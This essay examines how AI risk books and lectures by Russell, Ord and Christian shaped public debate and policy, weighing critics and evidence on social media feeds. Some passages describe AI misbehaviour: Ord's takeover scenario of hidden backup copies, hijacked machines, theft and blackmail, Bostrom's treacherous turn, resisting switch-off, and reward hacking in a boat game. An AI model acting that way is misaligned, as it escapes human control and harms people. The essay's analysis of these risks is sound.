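# How AI risk books and lectures of 2019–2021 influenced policy and public debate

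## The argument, its authors and how to trace their influence

Between 2019 and 2021, three books introduced general readers to the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because nobody can tell a machine, completely and correctly, what people want. Until then, mostly specialists had discussed this argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, and the writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* later that year. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series, in 2021. Ord gave the British government a set of proposals on extreme risks.

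Ministers, newspapers and international bodies now talk about dangerous AI fairly routinely, but this does not show that the books and lectures of 2019–2021 influenced them. Warnings about AI are far older than these works. Alan Turing told a learned society in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. A politician can also repeat a warning without any of the reasoning behind it. Tracing the authors' influence therefore requires establishing what they argued and what would count as evidence that somebody acted on it.

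### Why a better machine can do more harm

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model: people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives reinforcement learning as one instance. The designers supply a reward function, which attaches a number to each outcome, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than early ones. The system then learns a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

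maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (between 0 and 1) and E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. A route finder that minimises travel time follows the same pattern. Anything the designers leave out of r has no effect on which policy scores highest.

Objective misspecification means giving a machine an objective that leaves out or misstates something people care about, so that the machine does harm by pursuing it well. Russell argues that even a roughly right objective can produce bad results, and that a more capable machine can end up further from what its designers meant.

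In a toy example with invented numbers, a feed has two items to choose from. The sensational one gets 8 clicks per 100 views and is worth −2 to the reader. The useful one gets 5 clicks per 100 views and is worth +3. The designers want to serve their readers, but they can count only clicks, so they tell the system to maximise clicks.

| How often the system picks the sensational item | Clicks per 100 views | Average value to the reader |
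|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.7 | −1.5 |
| 100% (perfect optimiser) | 8 | −2 |

If p is the chance of showing the sensational item, which gets more clicks, the average value to readers is 3 − 5p. A system that chooses between the two items at random does readers a little good (0.5). One that picks the sensational item 90% of the time does them harm (−1.5), and one that always picks it does the most harm (−2). Anyone who measured only clicks would see steady improvement as the value to readers fell.

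The result depends on the numbers. If the useful item drew 9 clicks, the perfect optimiser would show it every time and readers would gain 3. So leaving something out hurts readers only if it competes with what the designers measured. Russell explained why he expected such competition in a 2014 comment for the website Edge, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced. He argued that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad.

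Russell's "often" leaves open the hard question of when this happens, which two researchers at the Berkeley centre he founded have studied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with L attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and limited resources that force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that mentions only J of them (J < L). If the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If an unmentioned attribute could still fall, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

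Whether the person ends up worse off depends on further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough, any such proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level if and only if, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the outcome as a whole stays good.

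They illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The best possible feed has 5 of each attribute, for a utility of 20. A feed fully optimised for the proxy has about 7.1 of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a utility of about 14.1. The early rise seems to me to matter most for policy, because a misspecified system can be a real improvement for a while, and that is when people come to rely on it.

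Russell writes that the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable". The theorem supports a weaker claim because it assumes that the proxy never changes. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, the person can end up better off. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs to show both that the proxy leaves out things people value and that the machine will interfere when people try to revise it. Russell argues that a capable machine will interfere because it cannot achieve its objective if somebody switches it off.

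A misstated objective can do as much damage as an incomplete one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the designers attach a small reward to an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. An agent that maximises its average reward then stays in the intermediate state, because going on to the goal would keep it away from that state for a very long time.

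### What the three authors wrote

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell says outright that AI research could be catastrophic if it succeeds in its current form, and names the fixed objective as the cause. Much of the article answers sceptics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that it might well understand, but that the problems would be "none of its concern" because they involve things people left out of its goal. He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

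Russell wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from what people do, an idea he models mathematically as an assistance game. Some readers have taken his proposal as a plan to give machines the right morals. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage of the book in which Russell calls that the most common misunderstanding.

Ord's *The Precipice* covers existential risks more broadly and estimates the probability of several, including AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the extract that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord starts from the reward function, which designers can write by hand or the system can learn. He argues that human values are too complex and subtle to write down, and that researchers are nowhere near able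 to infer them from behaviour. Even if they could infer one person's values, they would still have to account for many people who disagree and change their minds. He says any near-term attempt would give "only a flawed copy" of human values, and the more intelligent the system, the more the results of following the copy would differ from those of following the original.

Ord then adds that some developers will build systems to win wars or maximise profits, with little attention to ethics. This danger is not strictly misspecification, because the objective may state exactly what the developer wants while harming everybody else. He also describes how a system might take over by hiding backup copies on insecure computers, building a network of hijacked machines, stealing money, and bribing or blackmailing people into doing its physical work. Readers could easily remember this scenario and forget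 the argument about reward functions.

Ord calls the case "clearly speculative" and uses expert opinion to judge how speculative it is. In a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, 70 percent agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI with misaligned values might pose a risk, though agreeing that it "might" is a low bar. Half put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5 percent or more. Ord's use of the survey also ties his account to Russell's, so an official who cites *The Precipice* on AI may be repeating Russell's argument indirectly.

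Christian works mostly from systems that already exist. One of his cases in *The Alignment Problem* is a boat-racing game that the AI company OpenAI had described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers rewarded points, and the trained boat went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Another comes from a simulation by the researchers David Ackley and Michael Littman, who let artificial creatures evolve their own reward functions over seven million time steps. Creatures that liked being near trees survived, because trees hid them from predators. With age, they became so good at staying near trees that they never left to find food, and starved. This "tree senility" illustrates the argument well, because the creatures' reward function stayed the same while they got better at maximising it, though the reward came from evolution rather than a designer.

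Christian wanted to connect the debates about long-term AI safety and present-day fairness in machine learning. In the podcast interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he said he suspected that safety and fairness were the same project, whether the system is a six-parameter formula recommending parole or a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half the people he tried this idea on agreed. He broadly shares Russell's remedy, which is that a machine should treat even an explicit reward function as "mere evidence" of what its designers want. But a civil servant who read only Christian could reasonably conclude that the problem calls for better checks on parole software, which is far from Ord's concern with human survival.

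### How the matter had stood in 2014

The public had heard that AI might end badly five years before *Human Compatible*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether people could set up a "seed" AI so that they would survive an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which a machine improves itself. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 3*, a blog commentary from the same year, divides his case for doom into three theses, beginning with the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence on Earth.

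Bostrom had already discussed misspecified goals in his book. In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better. Bostrom uses the story to explain the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while weak and strikes once it is strong. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, shows how much of this argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. Without the jump, a single system would struggle to get decisively ahead, and people could find and correct bad goals by trial and error.

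The famous warnings of 2014 contained less argument. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They raised the possibility of an "explosive transition" and machines that out-manipulate human leaders, and complained that little serious research was under way. They did not explain why a machine would do anything harmful. Hawking later warned, in remarks quoted by the magazine Dazed, that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and that slowly evolving humans could not compete. In October of that year the entrepreneur Elon Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like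 ‘summoning the demon’*).

Russell was soon trying to replace the alarm with a research problem. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, describes a Cambridge lecture in which Russell began with the "dire warnings" of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, then discussed containment and value alignment, which means making a machine's goals match what people want.

Russell's version of the argument does not require machines to be conscious or to improve suddenly. He had written for Edge that the primary concern "is not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The harm comes from objectives that people gave the machines. He expects no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence, because machines are already far ahead of people in some tasks and far behind in others. The feed in the table above fits both points, since it is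 not conscious and gets worse gradually.

Without the jump, though, people may be able to fix trouble as it gradually appears. Adamczewski credits the gradual version of the case to the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, and he found that its supporters had argued it in less detail than Bostrom had argued his. The reply in a commentary accompanying his summary is that early misalignment may be visible but still hard to repair, and that people may keep using the system because it is "aligned enough" to be useful. That is plausible and fits the early rise in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it is a claim about how people and companies behave, so no theorem about reward functions can settle it. Ord still thinks progress may come very suddenly and gives this as a reason to start work early, but his account of flawed values doesn't depend on it.

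### Three levels of content

These texts differ in how much of the reasoning they contain, so it helps to name three positions. The general warning is that AI could be catastrophic. The alignment claim is that AI could be catastrophic because its aims may differ from ours. The misspecification argument is that its aims may differ from ours because people cannot fully specify what they want. Somebody who accepts the misspecification argument will normally accept the other two, but many people who issue the general warning have never thought about an AI's objectives.

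Musk's speech and the article in The Independent are both general warnings. Its authors come closest to the alignment claim when they write that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Russell signed that article in the same year that he set out the misspecification argument in full in his Edge comment. The labels therefore apply to texts rather than people, and a newspaper that interviews Russell may still print only a general warning.

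Careful work can also stop short of the full argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets out a six-premise case for existential catastrophe, but in his abstract the danger from AI systems begins "if their objectives are problematic", whatever the reason. An official who took up only that sentence would have the alignment claim without Russell's explanation for it.

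The argument's level of generality also affects what a government might do. A general warning supports almost any response, from funding research to banning the technology. The misspecification argument points more narrowly to how developers choose objectives and whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

### What would count as evidence of influence

British universities have to make claims of this kind officially. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, defines impact as an "effect on, change or benefit to" public policy, society and other areas beyond academia. Universities support their claims with five-page case studies, and they submitted more than 6,000 in the 2021 round, according to the public research funder UKRI (2023).

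Oxford's REF case study on *Superintelligence* reports sales of over 250,000 copies and an online audience of more than 7 million. It also states that the book, together with work by FHI researchers, led to changes in public understanding and to new policy. The sales figures don't establish that causal claim, and the university gains if assessors believe it. Cambridge's REF case study on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) ties its claims to numbered items of evidence, including a quotation from Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, about joint work on biosecurity. He was also vice-chair of the organisation that CSER's researchers had worked with, so he was well placed to know about the work but not entirely neutral.

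Similar wording is the weakest evidence that an author influenced a text. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and a minister who mentions King Midas may have read Russell, Wiener or Ovid. Rarer phrases are stronger evidence. If a document uses "standard model" in Russell's sense, someone who helped draft it had probably come across his work.

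An explicit citation removes most of that doubt. It shows that the drafters knew of a book, or at least wanted readers to think so, but not that the book changed their minds. A footnote to *The Precipice* may also support only a general warning, so the specificity of the footnoted claim matters as much as the source cited.

Documented access to officials shows that an author had the chance to persuade them. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report from the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), states that Ord has advised the United Nations, the World Health Organisation, the British Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, among others. The list comes from a report Ord co-wrote, and it gives no dates, subjects or results. Minutes of a meeting would be better evidence, and a draft that changed after the meeting would be much better.

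Even when a government adopts an author's proposal, other people may have been proposing the same thing. A government's decision to regulate AI, for example, does not by itself show that it took these authors' advice. Musk asked for "some regulatory oversight" in 2014, in remarks recorded in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, and he had offered no account of misspecified objectives. Russell wrote in the same year that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. Ord observed in 2020 that those who urge caution typically suggest research on alignment, not government regulation. However, Russell ended *Human Compatible* by calling for tighter governance, so the authors' positions were not fixed.

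The hardest part of tracing influence is showing that the outcome would have been different without the book or lecture. Direct proof is rare. It helps if officials say so themselves, particularly officials with no stake in the author's reputation, or if nobody else was making the proposal at the time. Policy changes made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are also much easier to connect to a book or lecture than later ones, because after the release every government had its own reasons to worry about AI.

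## Newspapers, critics and the social media example, 2019–2021

In October 2019, the month his book came out, Russell set out nearly all of his misspecification argument in a short New York Times article, which a blog reposted as *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019). He defines the standard model and points out that it applies well beyond AI, as when engineers design autopilots to minimise deviations from level flight and governments choose policies to speed up GDP growth. He calls the model a mistake, because people who give a wrong objective to a machine cleverer than themselves will lose. In his example, a climate control system given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels concludes that the human population should fall to zero. He sketches his remedy, guesses that the research could take a decade, and adds that regulation would then have to make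 developers adopt provably safe systems and retire the rest.

The extract from the book published the same month in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum gave the same reasoning to a technical audience. In both pieces Russell also wrote that social media algorithms already optimise clicks by manipulating what people prefer, with disastrous results for democracy. In the extract, this claim appears in the first paragraph.

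### What the reviewers passed on

Ian Sample of The Guardian called *Human Compatible* "the most important book on AI this year". A feature in Quanta Magazine (2020) probably gave the fullest account of the book's reasoning in the general press. It explained the whole misspecification argument, using a self-driving car as an example. Most people would say they want the car to avoid collisions, but a car designed only to do that brakes so often that it makes its passengers sick, and it may stall in the street because of a plastic bag blowing in front of it.

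The same feature explained the off-switch game, a small mathematical model behind Russell's remedy. A robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for its owner, Harriet. It thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking without asking is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask, and let Harriet switch it off if she dislikes the plan. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will say yes 60% of the time, and the room will then be worth +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, so Robbie does best by leaving the decision to her. The advantage disappears if Robbie is certain what she would decide, and it shrinks if Harriet is a poor judge of her own interests.

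Other coverage left out the reasoning altogether. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, somebody asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article with pictures of rampaging Terminators. Kanta Dihal (2020) retold this story from the book in her Physics Today review, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* Dihal, who ran a Cambridge project on how people imagine AI, praised Russell for his calm, but she gave only the general warning and never explained why a superintelligent machine would do harm. She also mistook Russell's definition of a beneficial machine, one that can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, for his definition of intelligence, and found it confusing. Russell defines intelligence in terms of the machine's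 *own* objectives, and his whole argument depends on this difference.

Reviews of *The Precipice* had less room for AI, which is one of many risks in Ord's book. The reviewer for the science magazine Undark (2020) reported Ord's fear of AI systems with goals very different from ours and his estimate of a one in ten chance that unaligned AI ends civilisation within a century, but did not explain why the goals would differ. Lack of space does not fully account for the omission, since the Spectator's reviewer explained in one sentence of *Accidents waiting to happen* (2020) that machines will find solutions that fit the letter of our instructions and miss the spirit. However, he misstated a result from the expert survey that Ord cites. He gave a one in 20 chance that AI causes human extinction, but the survey's 5 percent figure was for an "extremely bad" outcome, which is a wider category than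 extinction.

An essay in The New York Review of Books also included the full argument. The essayist added that researchers had not worked out how to build a system that detects and corrects errors in its own values, a point most newspaper accounts skip. These few pieces appeared mostly in publications with highly educated readers, so they are poor evidence of what the wider public took in. They do show that a non-specialist could learn the misspecification argument from either book and retell it correctly.

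### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

The best-known objection came from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He considers an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, which floods a town to do it. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands its instructions. Pinker argues that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them. He also thinks people who predict doom ignore the safety culture of modern societies, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen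 by more than 95 percent since the early twentieth century.

Russell's reply about intentions is the same one he gave Brooks, that a machine can fully understand what people wanted and still have no reason to provide it. Pinker can't easily reject this, because elsewhere in the same essay he insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and uses the point against people who expect clever machines to crave power. If intelligence and goals are separate, a machine can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it as intended. Pinker could answer that engineers will build machines whose goal is to do what the user meant. That is fairly close to what Russell wants, and the two would still disagree about whether engineers will do it without being urged to.

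In June 2020 the two men argued the matter out on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Pinker observed that the frightening stories all involve a machine with one goal, while even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this "a complete red herring". Several goals, once somebody has decided how much each one counts, amount to a single ranking of possible futures:

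U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

Here each g measures how far the machine has achieved one goal, and each w is the weight its designers gave that goal. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, however long the list is. Russell's example was the colour of the sky. Nobody would think to include it, because no one is proposing to change it. But a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. Russell granted that adding goals reduces the risk, but he denied that designers could ever know the list was complete.

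Their arguments about testing were more evenly matched. Russell pointed to Intel's Pentium chip, which had a fault in its arithmetic circuits that extensive testing missed. He argued that a very capable AI would be far harder to test, since testers would need to simulate everything it might do in the world. Pinker had a good answer, which was that the same complexity would also hinder the machine. It would have to learn about the world by experiment, at the world's own pace, and it could not foresee how billions of people would react. Russell accepted that some of the powers people imagine for superintelligence are physically impossible, but he didn't think the machine needed them. He borrowed a comparison from the inventor Danny Hillis, who treats the fossil fuel industry as a kind of algorithm that maximises profit and has outwitted everybody else. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation,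 that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

Russell's most effective reply was an anecdote. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, had told him that there was no real risk, because only a fool would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell offered click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see, as a counterexample. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped using it years earlier, and when Russell asked why, LeCun answered that it was the incorrect objective. The exchange refutes the idea that competent engineers never deploy a bad objective at scale. It also suggests that the company noticed and changed course, as Pinker would have predicted. But the case for catastrophe depends on whether people could still change course with a machine that had reason to stop them, which the exchange leaves open.

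Russell was also more optimistic on the podcast than his newspaper readers might have guessed. He said that if he were betting on the future, he would not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by either a technical solution or strong restrictions on development. He was describing a possible failure in the hope that people would prevent it, as a nuclear engineer might, but an 800-word newspaper article can easily leave out that qualification.

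### Can intelligence come apart from common sense?

Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist at Portland State University, answered Russell in The New York Times later the same month with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She went further than Pinker, arguing that human intelligence is strongly integrated, so that emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest. She thought a machine with general intelligence would develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society, rather than having them "inserted", and that its common sense and social judgement would restrain it. Mitchell doubted that anything like Russell's population-reducing climate machine could exist, because it would combine a vast general intellect with the literal-mindedness of a pocket calculator.

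Mitchell supports this with Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Human brain cells perform complex calculations all the time, but nobody can use them to add up a grocery bill, because the thinking self has no access to those calculations. Similarly, a thinking machine might not have the speed and precision of its hardware. Mitchell admits she cannot prove any of this. She concludes that speculation about aligning such machines cannot be a basis for policy.

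Russell's Spectrum extract, published before Mitchell's article, contained an answer to objections of this type. He cites what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, an idea he traces to David Hume: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He says engineers who work with reinforcement learning take this as given, because their algorithms accept any reward signal. This does not fully answer Mitchell, who could accept that the combination is possible in principle and still hold that nobody could reach general intelligence by a route that leaves human values out. But her argument also has a gap. Some people who grow up in human society and have plenty of common sense still pursue aims that ruin others, so even if general intelligence must bring social judgement with it, that judgement would not necessarily restrain the machine.

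David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, made a related complaint when he reviewed *Human Compatible* for Nature in October 2019. Russell had imagined a geoengineering robot that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to find any intelligence in it. He was not persuaded that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. The dispute is partly about what "intelligent" means. Russell calls a machine intelligent if it is good at achieving its objective, whatever that is, and he accused Pinker of using the word to mean behaving as we would wish. A very effective machine with the wrong aim would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

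Leslie also doubted whether such machines will ever exist, which is a separate, factual question. Mitchell expected generally intelligent AI to take many decades, if not centuries. Russell told Pinker that he was more conservative than most experts and would be reasonably confident of superintelligent AI only by the end of the century. As of 2026, both forecasts look too slow.

### Distant risks and present harms

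Some critics accepted the argument but thought it was taking up too much attention. Dihal mainly complained that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice. She agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few". Pinker said society has a limited "worry budget" and ought to spend it on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He mocked the idea that a tiny chance of extinction justifies any expense, since one could then demand precautions against toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them, it would be sensible to ask whether this was a good idea.

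The New York Review of Books essay expressed the complaint as arithmetic. If a century of civilisation is worth V, and Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe applies to every century, humanity can expect to last about six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. Permanently halving the risk would double this to 12V. The gain of 6V is six times the value of everything in the present century, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice now. Halving the risk again would gain another 12V, so each sacrifice creates a reason for a bigger one. The essayist concluded that Ord's way of thinking leads people to worry less about climate change than about "notional threats" such as rogue AI.

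That result depends mostly on the risk being halved permanently. If people halve it for this century only, and it then returns to one in six, the value of the future rises from 6V to 6.5V. That gain, half a century's worth of value, is still large, but it doesn't enslave anybody to the future. The essayist also found Ord's practical proposals reasonable and cheap. By Ord's estimate, the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing technological self-destruction as it does on ice cream, so it is hard to see what that spending could crowd out. Concern about these risks may still draw attention away from other problems, because newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time.

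Russell defended starting early with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers detected an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say how long the preparations would take. Russell's argument is a reply to people who say the danger is distant, but not to Dihal, who was asking how to divide effort between two problems that both need it.

Russell relied heavily on present harms to make the distant risk from superintelligence believable. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed this in his January 2020 review of *Human Compatible*. He admired the book for making superintelligence sound normal, and thought it did so by starting from problems readers already believed in, such as faked videos, biased algorithms and radicalising feeds. He was much less sure that all of these problems were real. He wrote that Russell included the necessary qualifications,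 but that a careless reader would miss them.

### The social media example

In *Human Compatible*, Russell goes beyond the usual complaint that social media feeds show people rubbish and argues that they change the people who use them. Designers typically tell the algorithm to maximise click-through. Russell says the algorithm can do this better by making users' clicks easier to predict than by supplying what they already like, and he thinks people with more extreme political views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences. He was still making the point in a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, saying that hundreds of nudges a day can move people a long way in their beliefs and preferences.

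Whether an algorithm gains anything by changing people depends on how far ahead it plans. In an example with invented numbers, a reader sees 100 items a week. If the items are moderate, the reader clicks on 5 each week. If they are extreme, the reader clicks on only 4 in the first week but develops a taste for them and clicks on 8 a week from then on. Over four weeks, moderate items get 20 clicks and extreme ones get 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28. A system that counts only this week's clicks will choose the moderate items, while one that plans for the month will choose the extreme ones and change the reader. A short-sighted system could also change people's tastes, but only by accident. Companies can also select for long-term effects themselves if they test several versions of a feed for months and keep whichever gets the most clicks.

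Russell's example combines three claims. The *proxy claim* is that feeds optimise something that poorly matches users' interests. The *amplification claim* is that they promote divisive material. The *preference-change claim* is that they alter what people want. Only the last is unique to Russell, and a study that supports one claim may have no bearing on the others.

The proxy claim has good support, starting with LeCun's admission about click-through. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers surveyed users to score each one on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each user's feed of posts from accounts they followed with the feed selected by X's algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to select posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The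 researchers suggest that people often respond to things because they are angry, and the algorithm treats the response as interest.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in 2023 about individual posts. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked to those in a chronological feed. It would be odd to conclude that someone who replies furiously to a post wanted to see more like it, although a sceptic could fairly argue that clicks reveal what people really want and surveys only what they like to think they want.

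### Do feeds promote divisive material?

In a study of X by Milli and colleagues, 62% of the political posts chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked a political out-group, against 38%. The algorithm increased both, but about half of the political posts in the chronological feed were angry too, which suggests that users supply a lot of the anger themselves.

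YouTube was the press's favourite example, but it is harder to judge. Quanta's feature called YouTube's recommendations the most alarming example of misaligned AI. Its evidence was largely one researcher's experience. After she watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, the site recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Alexander's review, published the same month, cited early studies that found the recommendations did not radicalise viewers and might do the opposite.

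In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020) categorised about 800 political channels and found that YouTube's recommendations mostly favoured mainstream ones. However, they collected the recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what the site offers someone with a long history of watching extreme videos. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) approximated viewing histories by training 100,000 automated accounts on videos of different political leanings. They report that the site steered accounts towards more partisan and more extreme videos, especially accounts on the right.

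People don't follow recommendations as reliably as automated accounts do. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 for *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Users who did not subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos. This is evidence against the popular view that recommendations gradually draw innocent viewers into extremism. It doesn't rule out that effect in 2016 or 2018, because YouTube announced changes in January 2019 to recommend less borderline content. Alexander had already raised the possibility that the older algorithms were much worse, but researchers can no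 longer run them to find out.

### Do feeds change what people want?

The most direct work on Russell's claim is a simulation study by his colleagues at Berkeley. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how to estimate, before a company deploys a recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. The researchers trained both short-sighted recommenders and ones that plan ahead. They compared the resulting preferences with two baselines, the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. When recommenders were penalized for unwanted shifts, users' preferences stayed much closer to these baselines than they did without the penalty.

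That is useful engineering, and it shows that the mechanism in Russell's claim can work. But it doesn't show that any company's feed behaves this way, because the users were simulated too, and the paper presents real user data as a future application. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, still announced that the study, which Russell worked on, had "revealed" that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. Readers could easily have thought that the study had found a real platform doing this.

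Experiments on real users suggest more modest effects. During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users of Facebook and Instagram saw. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied more than 20,000 participants on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in a study of about 23,000 people and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

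These results are weaker evidence against Russell than they look. Three months with a different feed may not undo years with the old one, and the participants still lived among people who had the usual feed. Meta also made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the comparison group did not have the usual feed throughout.

Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. After ten days, warmth towards the opposing party had fallen by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw more hostility, and risen by about the same amount among those who saw less. *The Political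 Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump. Moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. If an algorithm can shift opinions but switching it off does not shift them back, that could help explain the null results from Facebook.

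What a feed shows can change some political opinions and feelings, usually by a little. Russell goes further and claims that the algorithm changes people *in order to* make them predictable. None of these experiments measured whether users became easier to predict, or whether the algorithm gained clicks as a result. A feed that promotes angry posts because they get replies today would produce all the shifts the researchers found, even if it had no tendency to reshape its users. The evidence is strong for the proxy claim, fairly strong for the amplification claim on X and mixed for it elsewhere. The evidence for the kind of preference change Russell described consists of a plausible mechanism and a simulation.

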